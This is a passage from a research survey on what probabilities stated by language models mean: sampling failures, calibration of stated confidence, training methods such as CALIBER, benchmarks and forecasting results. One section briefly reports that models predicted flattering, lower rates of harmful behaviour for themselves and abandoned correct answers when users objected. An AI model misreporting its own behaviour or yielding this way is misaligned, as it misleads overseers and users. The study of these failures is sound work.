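On the factual questions, choosing the response with the highest stated probability was only slightly more accurate than taking the first item on a plain list. With VS-Standard, the response with the highest stated probability was right on 32.9% of the questions, while the first answer from the list prompt was right on 31.3%. At least one of the five VS-Standard responses was right on 44.8% of the questions, so on about 12% the model listed a right answer but ranked a wrong one above it.

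*A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (September 2026) describes a system that asks a language model for probabilities but doesn't use them to accept, reject or weight the model's outputs. The model writes five conversations at a time, each with a probability, for training voice assistants that can listen while they speak. The paper states that these probabilities "serve as a prompting device".

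One test used 45 conversations per condition, all on the same topic. Asking for one conversation at a time produced 631 different words, while asking for five with probabilities produced 874. A measure of the number of distinct meanings in the set also rose, from 2.3 to 3.8. But the gaps between turns varied less, with their standard deviation falling from 0.51 to 0.35 seconds.

The experiment doesn't show that the probabilities caused the gains. The prompt also told the model to explore different interpretations and wording, and the test had no condition with five conversations but no probabilities. If the goal is only to get more varied conversations, though, the numbers don't need to be accurate or even meaningful.

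### Confidence before and after reasoning

Even when it is clear which event a probability refers to, the right number depends on the information available. In Jhang's example, someone sees wet ground and people with umbrellas and concludes that it has rained. Hearing about a water-splashing festival nearby should make that person less sure.

To test whether models make such adjustments, Jhang asked for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then asked again in a separate call with one more sentence of information. In all 15 model configurations, the average change was 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. In 13 of them, the change was clearly smaller when the prompt introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. These stated probabilities depend on the evidence, and usually on how the prompt presents it. The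 dataset records only which way each probability should move, so we can't tell from this test whether the changes were the right size.

A model's own reasoning is also new information. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish between two questions about correctness. Before the model reasons, its confidence should answer "Can I solve this?", and afterwards it should answer "Is this answer right?" In symbols, if x is the question, z the reasoning and ŷ the answer, the two quantities are

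confidence before = P(correct | x)

confidence after = P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six of ten attempts. The right confidence before reasoning is 60% on every attempt, including the four that will fail. If the model can partly recognise its mistakes, the right confidence after reasoning might be 90% for each successful attempt and 15% for each failed one. The average is still 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%, but the later figures are much more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

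The confidence a model states before reasoning mixes two meanings from the earthquake example. It concerns whether the answer will be correct, but it also describes how often this particular model succeeds, so a better model should give a higher number for the same question.

CALIBER is a training method, not a prompt. Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write one number before reasoning and another after answering. During training, the model attempted each problem 32 times. The reward for the first number depended on how close it was to the share of those attempts that succeeded, and the reward for the second depended on whether the answer the model had just given was right.

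When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the smaller model first stated a probability of 0.20. During its reasoning it identified her employer as the fictional lawyer Perry Mason, and it ended with a probability of 0.90. On a problem about flu, its stated probability started at 0.80. The question asked for a whole number, but the model set up an equation with no whole-number solution. It then guessed 14, which was wrong, and ended with a probability of 0.30.

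Finlay and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the method. The averages on mathematics problems show smaller changes:

| Model | Outcome | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Right | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| 7 billion parameters | Wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| 30 billion parameters | Right | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| 30 billion parameters | Wrong | 0.912 | 0.646 |

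Before reasoning, the larger model's confidence was almost the same whether its answer turned out right or wrong. After reasoning, its confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 22 points. Its average confidence fell from about 93% before reasoning to about 83% after, close to the 82% of problems it solved. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model's confidence before reasoning was much further from its accuracy. It averaged about 88%, but the model answered only about 5% of the questions correctly.

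Finlay and colleagues also trained both models with the two targets swapped. On the mathematics problems, the swap made the larger model's final confidence less well calibrated and very slightly improved the smaller model's. On three other sets of questions, it raised the calibration error of both models. The distinction between the targets therefore seems to matter most when the questions differ from those used in training.

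Someone with text-only access can ask for either number, but its position in the reply doesn't guarantee which one the model gives. A reasoning model may work through the whole problem before it writes any visible text, so a confidence stated at the top of the reply can already take that reasoning into account. Turning off the reasoning mode, where the provider allows it, gives a number closer to the confidence before reasoning. But it may also change how often the model answers correctly, which is what the number is supposed to estimate.

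## Distributions a model can describe but not sample from

A stated probability could estimate several quantities, and the easiest to check is how often the model itself gives an answer, because that takes only repeated runs. The stated probability and the measured frequency can differ widely. For example, a model may write that an outcome should come up 70% of the time, then produce it in every run.

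In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models, including ChatGPT-4, produced uneven distributions. Instruction tuning (post-training on instructions and responses) increased the error.

### One answer in every call

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put a target distribution in the prompt and asked GPT-4o for a single outcome. They made 200 separate calls per target at temperature 1.

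| Target in the prompt | GPT-4o's answers | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time | 0.30 |
| A 30%, B 70% | B every time | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5, half each, and never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option every time | 0.60 |
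| 1 to 5, equally often | One number 94% of the time | 0.74 |

The instruction does affect the model's answer, since swapping the two probabilities changes it from A to B. In the fifth row, the model follows the "never" but not the "half each". It seems to use the distribution only to pick the single best answer.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in eight models. The prompts asked for a "1" with probability p, and the share of "1" answers jumped from near 0% to near 100% as p passed 50%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it chose "sun" much more often. When the prompt lowered the probability of "sun" to 49%, the model never chose it.

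A model that has learned to give correct answers might well behave this way. Suppose the right answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B the rest is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Both papers suggest that rewards for single correct answers contribute to the problem, though neither tests this directly.

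GPT-4o samples no better when the prompt asks for a random choice without giving probabilities. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

### Prompts that ask for a draw and prompts that ask for a description

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five targets. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call. One of these gave the model its measured frequencies, another named the bias and told the model to counteract it, and a third gave twenty examples in the right proportions. The average TV was 0.52 for the plain request and at least 0.43 for every other version. A few individual results were much better, and the best was 0.11 for a fair coin with step-by-step reasoning.

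The other two prompts asked for a description. One had the model list twenty outcomes in a single reply, and the other had it write out the probabilities, from which a program made 200 draws. Both had an average TV of 0.03. A perfect sampler making 200 draws would average about 0.04 on these targets, so neither prompt had any measurable error.

One of the eight failed prompts told the model to think of a random number u between 0 and 1 and choose the outcome whose range contains u. For the 70/30 target, that means A if u is below 0.70. Over 200 calls, the model's values of u ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time. The prompt failed because the model couldn't supply a random number, although it followed the rest of the procedure correctly.

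A list of outcomes is also less random than it looks. Jang and colleagues found that the model wrote the outcomes in nearly the same order in every list. When they asked for a list of one outcome, the original failure returned. Yang and Zhang asked for ten decisions per call, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and most models usually gave exactly one "1". Random draws would give exactly one in only 35% of calls, and three or more in 18%. A list can therefore have the right proportions but too little variation from one list to the next, which matters when simulating rare events.

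### Why a higher temperature does not help

For a 70/30 split, the logit of A should exceed that of B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In GPT-4o the difference was 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. The difference was 6.5 when the prompt gave no target, so stating the 70/30 distribution made the model's choice more one-sided.

Sampling divides this difference by the temperature, so reducing it from 14.75 to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only 0.06% of the time. The required temperature also varies by target. Jang and colleagues calculate that the target with five unequal options would need about 56.

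### How post-training widens the gap

The same study compared three base models with their post-trained versions, again on five targets.

| Model | Average TV, base | Average TV, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on both targets with five unequal options. Llama was an exception to the overall pattern on the 70/30 target, where its post-trained version had a TV of 0.02 and its base had 0.15.

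The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none, which may have affected the comparison. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added the difference between the base and post-trained weights to the base model in steps. For Qwen2.5, the average TV rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, so the examples can't explain the whole gap.

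More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, whose extra training contained no instructions, had a TV of 0.17, slightly better than the base model. OLMo-2's developers released a version from each stage of training, and the TV rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers.

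Part of the increase comes before preference training, as with the loss of diversity in Tulu 3, so typicality bias can't be the only cause. The gap also appears in Mistral, whose developer describes a process with no preference training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) also links the numbers models pick most often to instruction tuning.

### Is the description only a copy of the prompt?

If a prompt gives "A 70%, B 30%" and the model writes the same numbers back, it has only copied them, so its success with descriptions would be little evidence of its knowledge. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is the easier task and argue that this is a reason to use it. Tests in which the prompt doesn't contain the distribution are a better answer to the objection.

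Yang and Zhang gave five models a problem from genetics. An RNA fragment matches genes A and B equally well, and so far 1,000 other fragments have matched only A and 1,500 only B. To keep the totals representative, a program should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models calculated the 40% themselves but almost never chose A.

Jang and colleagues' main test uses public opinion. Some researchers replace survey respondents with language models by describing a person in the prompt, asking a survey question, and pooling the answers from many such personas. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the alternative method, they used a single call with no persona to ask for the percentage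 of the population that would choose each answer.

The description was closer to the real survey results than the pooled answers were, with an average TV distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46. A VS prompt did about as well as the description, at 0.23.

The simulated respondents' answers varied very little. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, the model gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. One real person would probably repeat an answer too, but a persona with only six attributes stands for many real people, who disagree with one another.

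Choosing personas to match the people who answered each question didn't help (the TV was 0.48). Even on the 25 questions where the description was least accurate, its TV was 0.34, still better than the 0.49 for personas, so its advantage isn't limited to familiar topics.

The survey test compares both methods with real opinion, but Jang and colleagues also compared the methods with each other for two smaller models. The total variation distance between Qwen3-8B's pooled answers and the distribution it described was 0.51, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.56. Copying from the prompt can't explain these gaps, since the prompt gave no percentages.

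The models may have seen the published survey results in training, in which case their descriptions are partly recalled. Jang and colleagues warn that the descriptions may be less accurate for populations the training data covers poorly, where there may be no survey to check them against. An error of 0.22 is also large, since 22% of the responses would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution.

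### Varying the prompt between calls

Some applications need individual answers rather than a description of their distribution. In a simulated town, for example, each character's next action depends on what that character said before. For such cases, Jang and colleagues propose prompt perturbation, which randomly varies the form of the prompt from call to call without increasing the number of calls. Each prompt uses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three positions for the persona, which makes 36 combinations.

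On the survey questions, this lowered GPT-4o's TV from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 of the questions, varying only the order of the options gave 60% of the improvement and varying only the phrasing gave 56%. Moving the persona added almost nothing to these two, and changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words together gave only 13%.

When a model nearly always gives one answer, almost any added variety, even pure noise, will lower the TV. Two results suggest that the added variety is more than noise. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans correlated better with the real ones (0.68, up from 0.57). For both Qwen models, the pooled answers were also closer to the model's own description than to an even split between the options.

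With GPT-4o, the method is still much less accurate than asking the model to describe the distribution. It also can't produce opinions to which a model never gives a high probability. On eight two-option questions, it made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate, raising its TV from 0.15 to 0.22. Jang and colleagues don't know why changing the order of the options changes a model's answer.

### Verbalised rejection sampling

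Xiao and colleagues keep the model involved in each draw but take some of the randomness from outside. Their method, verbalised rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical algorithm. To draw a 0 or a 1 with stated probabilities:

1. A program flips a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1.
2. The prompt tells the model the target distribution, the distribution of the proposals, and the value proposed.
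3. The model reasons in writing and replies T to accept the value or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps an accepted value. After a rejection, it starts again with a new flip.

If P(x) is the target probability of a value and Q(x) is the probability that the coin proposes it, the correct chance of accepting is

A(x) = P(x) / [M × Q(x)]

where M is the larger of the two ratios P(x)/Q(x). Suppose the target is 30% ones. Then M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43. Out of 100 flips, it would keep about 50 zeros and 21 ones, and 21/71 is about 30%.

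Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets from 0% to 100% ones, with 100 draws for each. This table gives the average TV per target across four wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Direct request | Verbalised rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeekV3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A perfect sampler would average about 0.03 with this many draws, so for three of the models little error remains.

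This is surprising, because accepting a 1 with probability 0.43 is itself a biased coin flip, which is just what models do badly. But the model has to make that choice only when the coin proposes the less likely value, because it should always accept the other. If its chance of accepting the less likely value is off by at most c, and it always accepts the other, the error of the result satisfies

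TV ≤ mc / (1 − mc)

where m is the larger of the two target probabilities. For the 30% target and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.075, compared with 0.1 for a direct draw with the same bias. The advantage shrinks as the target approaches 0% or 100%.

Even a model that always chose the likelier of accept and reject would gain from this method. Averaged over all targets, its TV would fall from 0.25 to about 0.14, because the fair coin supplies some of the randomness.

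The wording of the prompt also contributes, though nobody has explained how. Llama often left out M when it calculated the chance of accepting. When Xiao and colleagues told it to include M, the calculation became correct, but the average TV rose from 0.06 to 0.07. The tests and proofs cover only distributions with two outcomes.

### Letting a program make the draw

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the probabilities and have a program sample from them, as in Jang and colleagues' test. A program that can flip a fair coin can also draw from a 70/30 distribution. The draw adds no bias, so all the remaining error comes from the stated probabilities.

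Models with tools can run such a program themselves. Yang and Zhang report that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies when a user explicitly asked them to use code, though they don't show the data. They add that in a more complicated task, a model may not detect the need for a random draw. The interface can be very simple. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), some models get a random number by ending a message with a fixed line of text.

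A user can also put a random number in the prompt. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites work in which frontier models that sampled poorly on their own could convert supplied random numbers into draws from a target distribution. Another technique tells the model to write its own random string first and derive its choice from that. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these strings favour certain characters, which biases the draws, and proposes combining two such strings by arithmetic.

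For stories, as in VS, a program can choose only among the candidates the model has written.

### A small model that states the distribution but gets the probabilities wrong

A program can draw accurate samples only if the numbers it receives are accurate. Arabi and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When the prompt said that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "Heads" a token probability of 0.678. Unlike GPT-4o, it made the rare outcome the more likely one. Changing the temperature can't correct this, because it doesn't change which outcome is more likely.

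Most of the targets are standard statistical distributions, such as the number of heads in several flips. For five of six types, the model named the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But naming a distribution is easier than calculating the probability of each outcome. When a VS prompt asked for outcomes with probabilities, most replies weren't in a usable format, and the usable lists had a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target.

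The next table shows results on 100 targets from types of distribution the trained models had not seen in training. The error is the median TV after subtracting the TV a perfect sampler would get.

| Method | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.589 | – |
| Random string added to the prompt | 0.546 | 7% |
| VS, pooling ten replies per target | 0.518 | 12% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 19% |
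| Training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 31% |
| Training with the new reward | 0.376 | 36% |

The 12% is the best result for VS. With one reply per target, VS did worse than the direct request. The 19% is not achievable in practice, because finding the best temperature required knowing the correct distribution and the model's exact probabilities.

The new reward addresses a problem with grading random answers, which is that no single answer is right or wrong. The training method generates 64 answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer received one score for how well the group matched the target, all the scores would equal the average and the model would learn nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each answer by

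2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other 63)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model gives 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A has a reward of 2 × (0.70 − 59/63) = −0.47, and each B has a reward of 2 × (0.30 − 3/63) = +0.50, so training makes B more common.

For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, this lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. On most types of distribution used in training, it removed 79% of the error, and the model's scores on general tests hardly changed. Training directly on the stated probabilities fitted those targets even better, but the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 51% to 28%. Arabi and colleagues note that they had not tuned that method to preserve other abilities.

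These results don't settle how well prompting works on large models. Zhang and colleagues developed VS on much larger models and reported bigger gains with scale. Arabi and colleagues say their VS result applies only at 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which were no better at direct sampling, but didn't try VS on them. In Jang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote lists within 0.10 of every target, but those targets were simpler because the prompt stated every probability and the model had nothing to calculate.

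### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated their test on five further models. These are the averages over five targets, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | TV, one draw per call | TV, list of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

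The gap is smaller in some of these models but still large in all of them. They also differ a lot when asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total.

The failure also depends on the task and the language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English, but always gave the same number when prompted in Chinese. Most of the models were close to uniform when asked for a random four-digit PIN. But with 10,000 possible PINs, detecting any bias subtler than a few strong favourites takes a very large number of calls.

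Evidence on models from the second half of 2026 points the same way but is narrower. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports that answers were concentrated when models had to pick six numbers out of 49. Each model was called 200 times on 1 September, and the models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) finds a related problem in groups of reasoning models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both papers show that uneven choices persist, but neither had a model describe a distribution and then sample from it, so they don't measure the gap between describing and sampling.

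### Predicting the model's own behaviour

Even if a model can't sample from a distribution it describes, it might be able to describe the distribution of its own answers. For example, GPT-4o might be able to report that it picks 42 most of the time. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested a broader version of this ability by measuring how often models behave in certain ways in different situations and asking the models to predict those rates.

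One of the nine tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. A good self-prediction would be higher for the subjects where the model gives way more often. Blandfort and Pawar scored this with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no relation. The averages over all nine tests and twelve model configurations, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were:

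| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
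| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers therefore contained some information about how AI systems behave, but almost none that was specific to the model answering. Larger models did not clearly do better. Asking a model about itself also made its answers more flattering. When predicting from a description, models gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

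These tests concern rates of behaviour across many questions, which may be harder to predict than the answers to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting their responses to single prompts, but not at making broader predictions. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

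## Stated confidence and whether the answer is right

Someone who asks a model for an answer and a percentage usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't show this, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Researchers have tested stated confidence on questions with known answers, and the results vary widely. Some systems forecast world events about as well as professional forecasters, while some small models state more than 90% confidence on average but get about a quarter of their answers right.

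### The first experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The model became reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem it was not trained on. GPT-3 finds different problems hard than people do, so it could not have become calibrated by copying how people express doubt. It also did not simply learn to write out the uncertainty already in its logits.

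In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models to state their confidence, without training them to do so. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. One likely reason is that post-training had made the token probabilities worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences distorts them.

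A model's stated confidence can be more reliable than its token probabilities and still be too high. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared ways to prompt for confidence, sample several replies and combine them, using five types of dataset. They found that models were often overconfident, though more capable models did better.

### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test of 15 models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and kept them private so that no model could have met them in training. There are 50 questions of each type:

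- physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- the exact word at some position in a well-known book
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, as a whole number, and said that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. The table lists the leading models, the human tester, and the five models that scored worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875. The last column shows the score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For an accuracy of q, that score is q(1 − q).

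| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
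| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The choice of baseline partly explains why a model can score worse than a blind guesser. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.22, which is also worse than 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 scored better than 0.22. Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse than it would have by always stating the same probability. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

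The last column also changes how the top scorers compare. Much of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score comes from its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from its stated confidence than Gemini did, and the human tester gained the most, with a score about half what a constant figure would have given.

GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested but did no better than some older ones.

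The human comparison used one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute for each. One person's results are too little to show how people in general would do. Mixing question types also makes good scores easier to get, because a model can gain a lot just by recognising that the kiosk question calls for a guess and the square root question doesn't. Stating only the correct average for each type of question would have given the volunteer a score of 0.157.

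The better models stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right far more often than that, so some of the answers may have been easier to guess than intended. The questions are all in English and multiple-choice, outsiders can't inspect them, and every model got the same prompt. The three runs show how much a score varies from run to run, but not how much it would change with 200 other questions. The test predates GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so we can't infer much from its ranking about the strongest current models.

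### Small models on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested much smaller models. All five in the main analysis had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. On the hardest test, MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options and guessing would get 10% right, the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
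|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated ones for every model here, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for larger models. The calibration error of token probabilities depends partly on how it is defined, and Karmakar and Chatterjee report that one choice of definition changed the error by 0.149 on average. The gaps in the table are about two to four times that size. Karmakar and Chatterjee also repeated the test with percentages instead of decimals, and every model still overstated its confidence.

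On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two kinds of confidence was usually close to zero or slightly favoured the written one. A model that nearly always states about 90% confidence will look well calibrated on a set of questions where it gets 90% right, and very poorly calibrated on a set where it gets 25% right. Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the disagreement between studies of verbalised confidence.

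Language also affects how stated confidence compares with token probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in African languages. The calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two errors were about equal. The extra error in stated confidence remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so differences in the chosen options don't fully explain it.

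Some replies contain no usable confidence number. With one prompt wording, a program could read a confidence in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a test of film-review sentiment. With most other wordings, it could read one most of the time, so an average over all the wordings would obscure this failure.

### Newer models on trivia

Stated confidence tracked correctness much better for two newer models on a fairly easy test. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and kept 99 of them. Sonnet got 91.9% right and DeepSeek 90.9%. The AUROC of the stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Their Brier scores were 0.049 and 0.042, clearly better than the 0.074 and 0.083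 they would have scored by stating the same confidence every time.

These numbers are rough because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers. Meyer and colleagues rechecked the answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and found that seven across the two models were right. They don't describe a similar check of the answers marked right, so the accuracies may be slightly too high.

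The way the prompt asks for confidence also affects the answer. Meyer and colleagues kept the model's answers fixed and asked in a second call how likely each one was to be right. DeepSeek's stated confidence then averaged 77.6%, well below its accuracy. Switching between two equivalent wordings of this question changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

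A good result on trivia does not carry over to every other task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so a stated 90% on this task is better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer is correct.

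### Forecasting

The strongest evidence for trusting written probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and human professionals since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the most recent one, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935).

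For a yes-or-no question on which the event happens, the score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 70% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. An average score of −0.26 means the bots' probabilities for the actual outcomes were about 0.3% lower than the professionals' (a relative difference, using the geometric mean). In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, or about 18% lower.

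*FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) prints the prompt for Metaculus's own bots, which run on many different models. The prompt includes a summary of recent news and tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about. The model must end its reply with a percentage, which is a verbalised probability.

But the forecasts that nearly matched the professionals' drew on more than one reply from one model. Even the simple bots that Metaculus runs search the news, send the prompt five times and combine the forecasts. The leading bots do more. The winner of the spring tournament runs several research tools in parallel, opens the web pages that will decide each question, and combines several runs. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is then the median of its members' forecasts.

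Combining the bots into a team explains a modest part of the result. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus also used teams in 2025, so teamwork can't explain the improvement from −20 to near zero. Most of it must come from better models and better scaffolding, which is the software around the model that does the research and combines the runs.

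The effects of scaffolding and newer models are harder to separate. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, which suggests that scaffolding now matters more. However, the bot in 18th place used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, so some of the difference is due to newer models. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one with more reasoning scored higher. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

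A second benchmark gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The leading system writes its own sub-questions, searches for evidence and combines several models. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

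Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some systems may largely be copying prediction market prices, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair for questions that also appear on a market. A copied price can be an accurate probability, but it is not evidence that the model can judge uncertainty by itself.

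A forecaster also usually has a base rate to start from, whereas a model that has just answered a factual question must estimate whether its own memory or reasoning failed. Good forecasts show that models can give accurate probabilities after research and several attempts, but they aren't evidence that the 95% beside an ordinary chatbot answer is accurate.

### Why stated confidence is often too high

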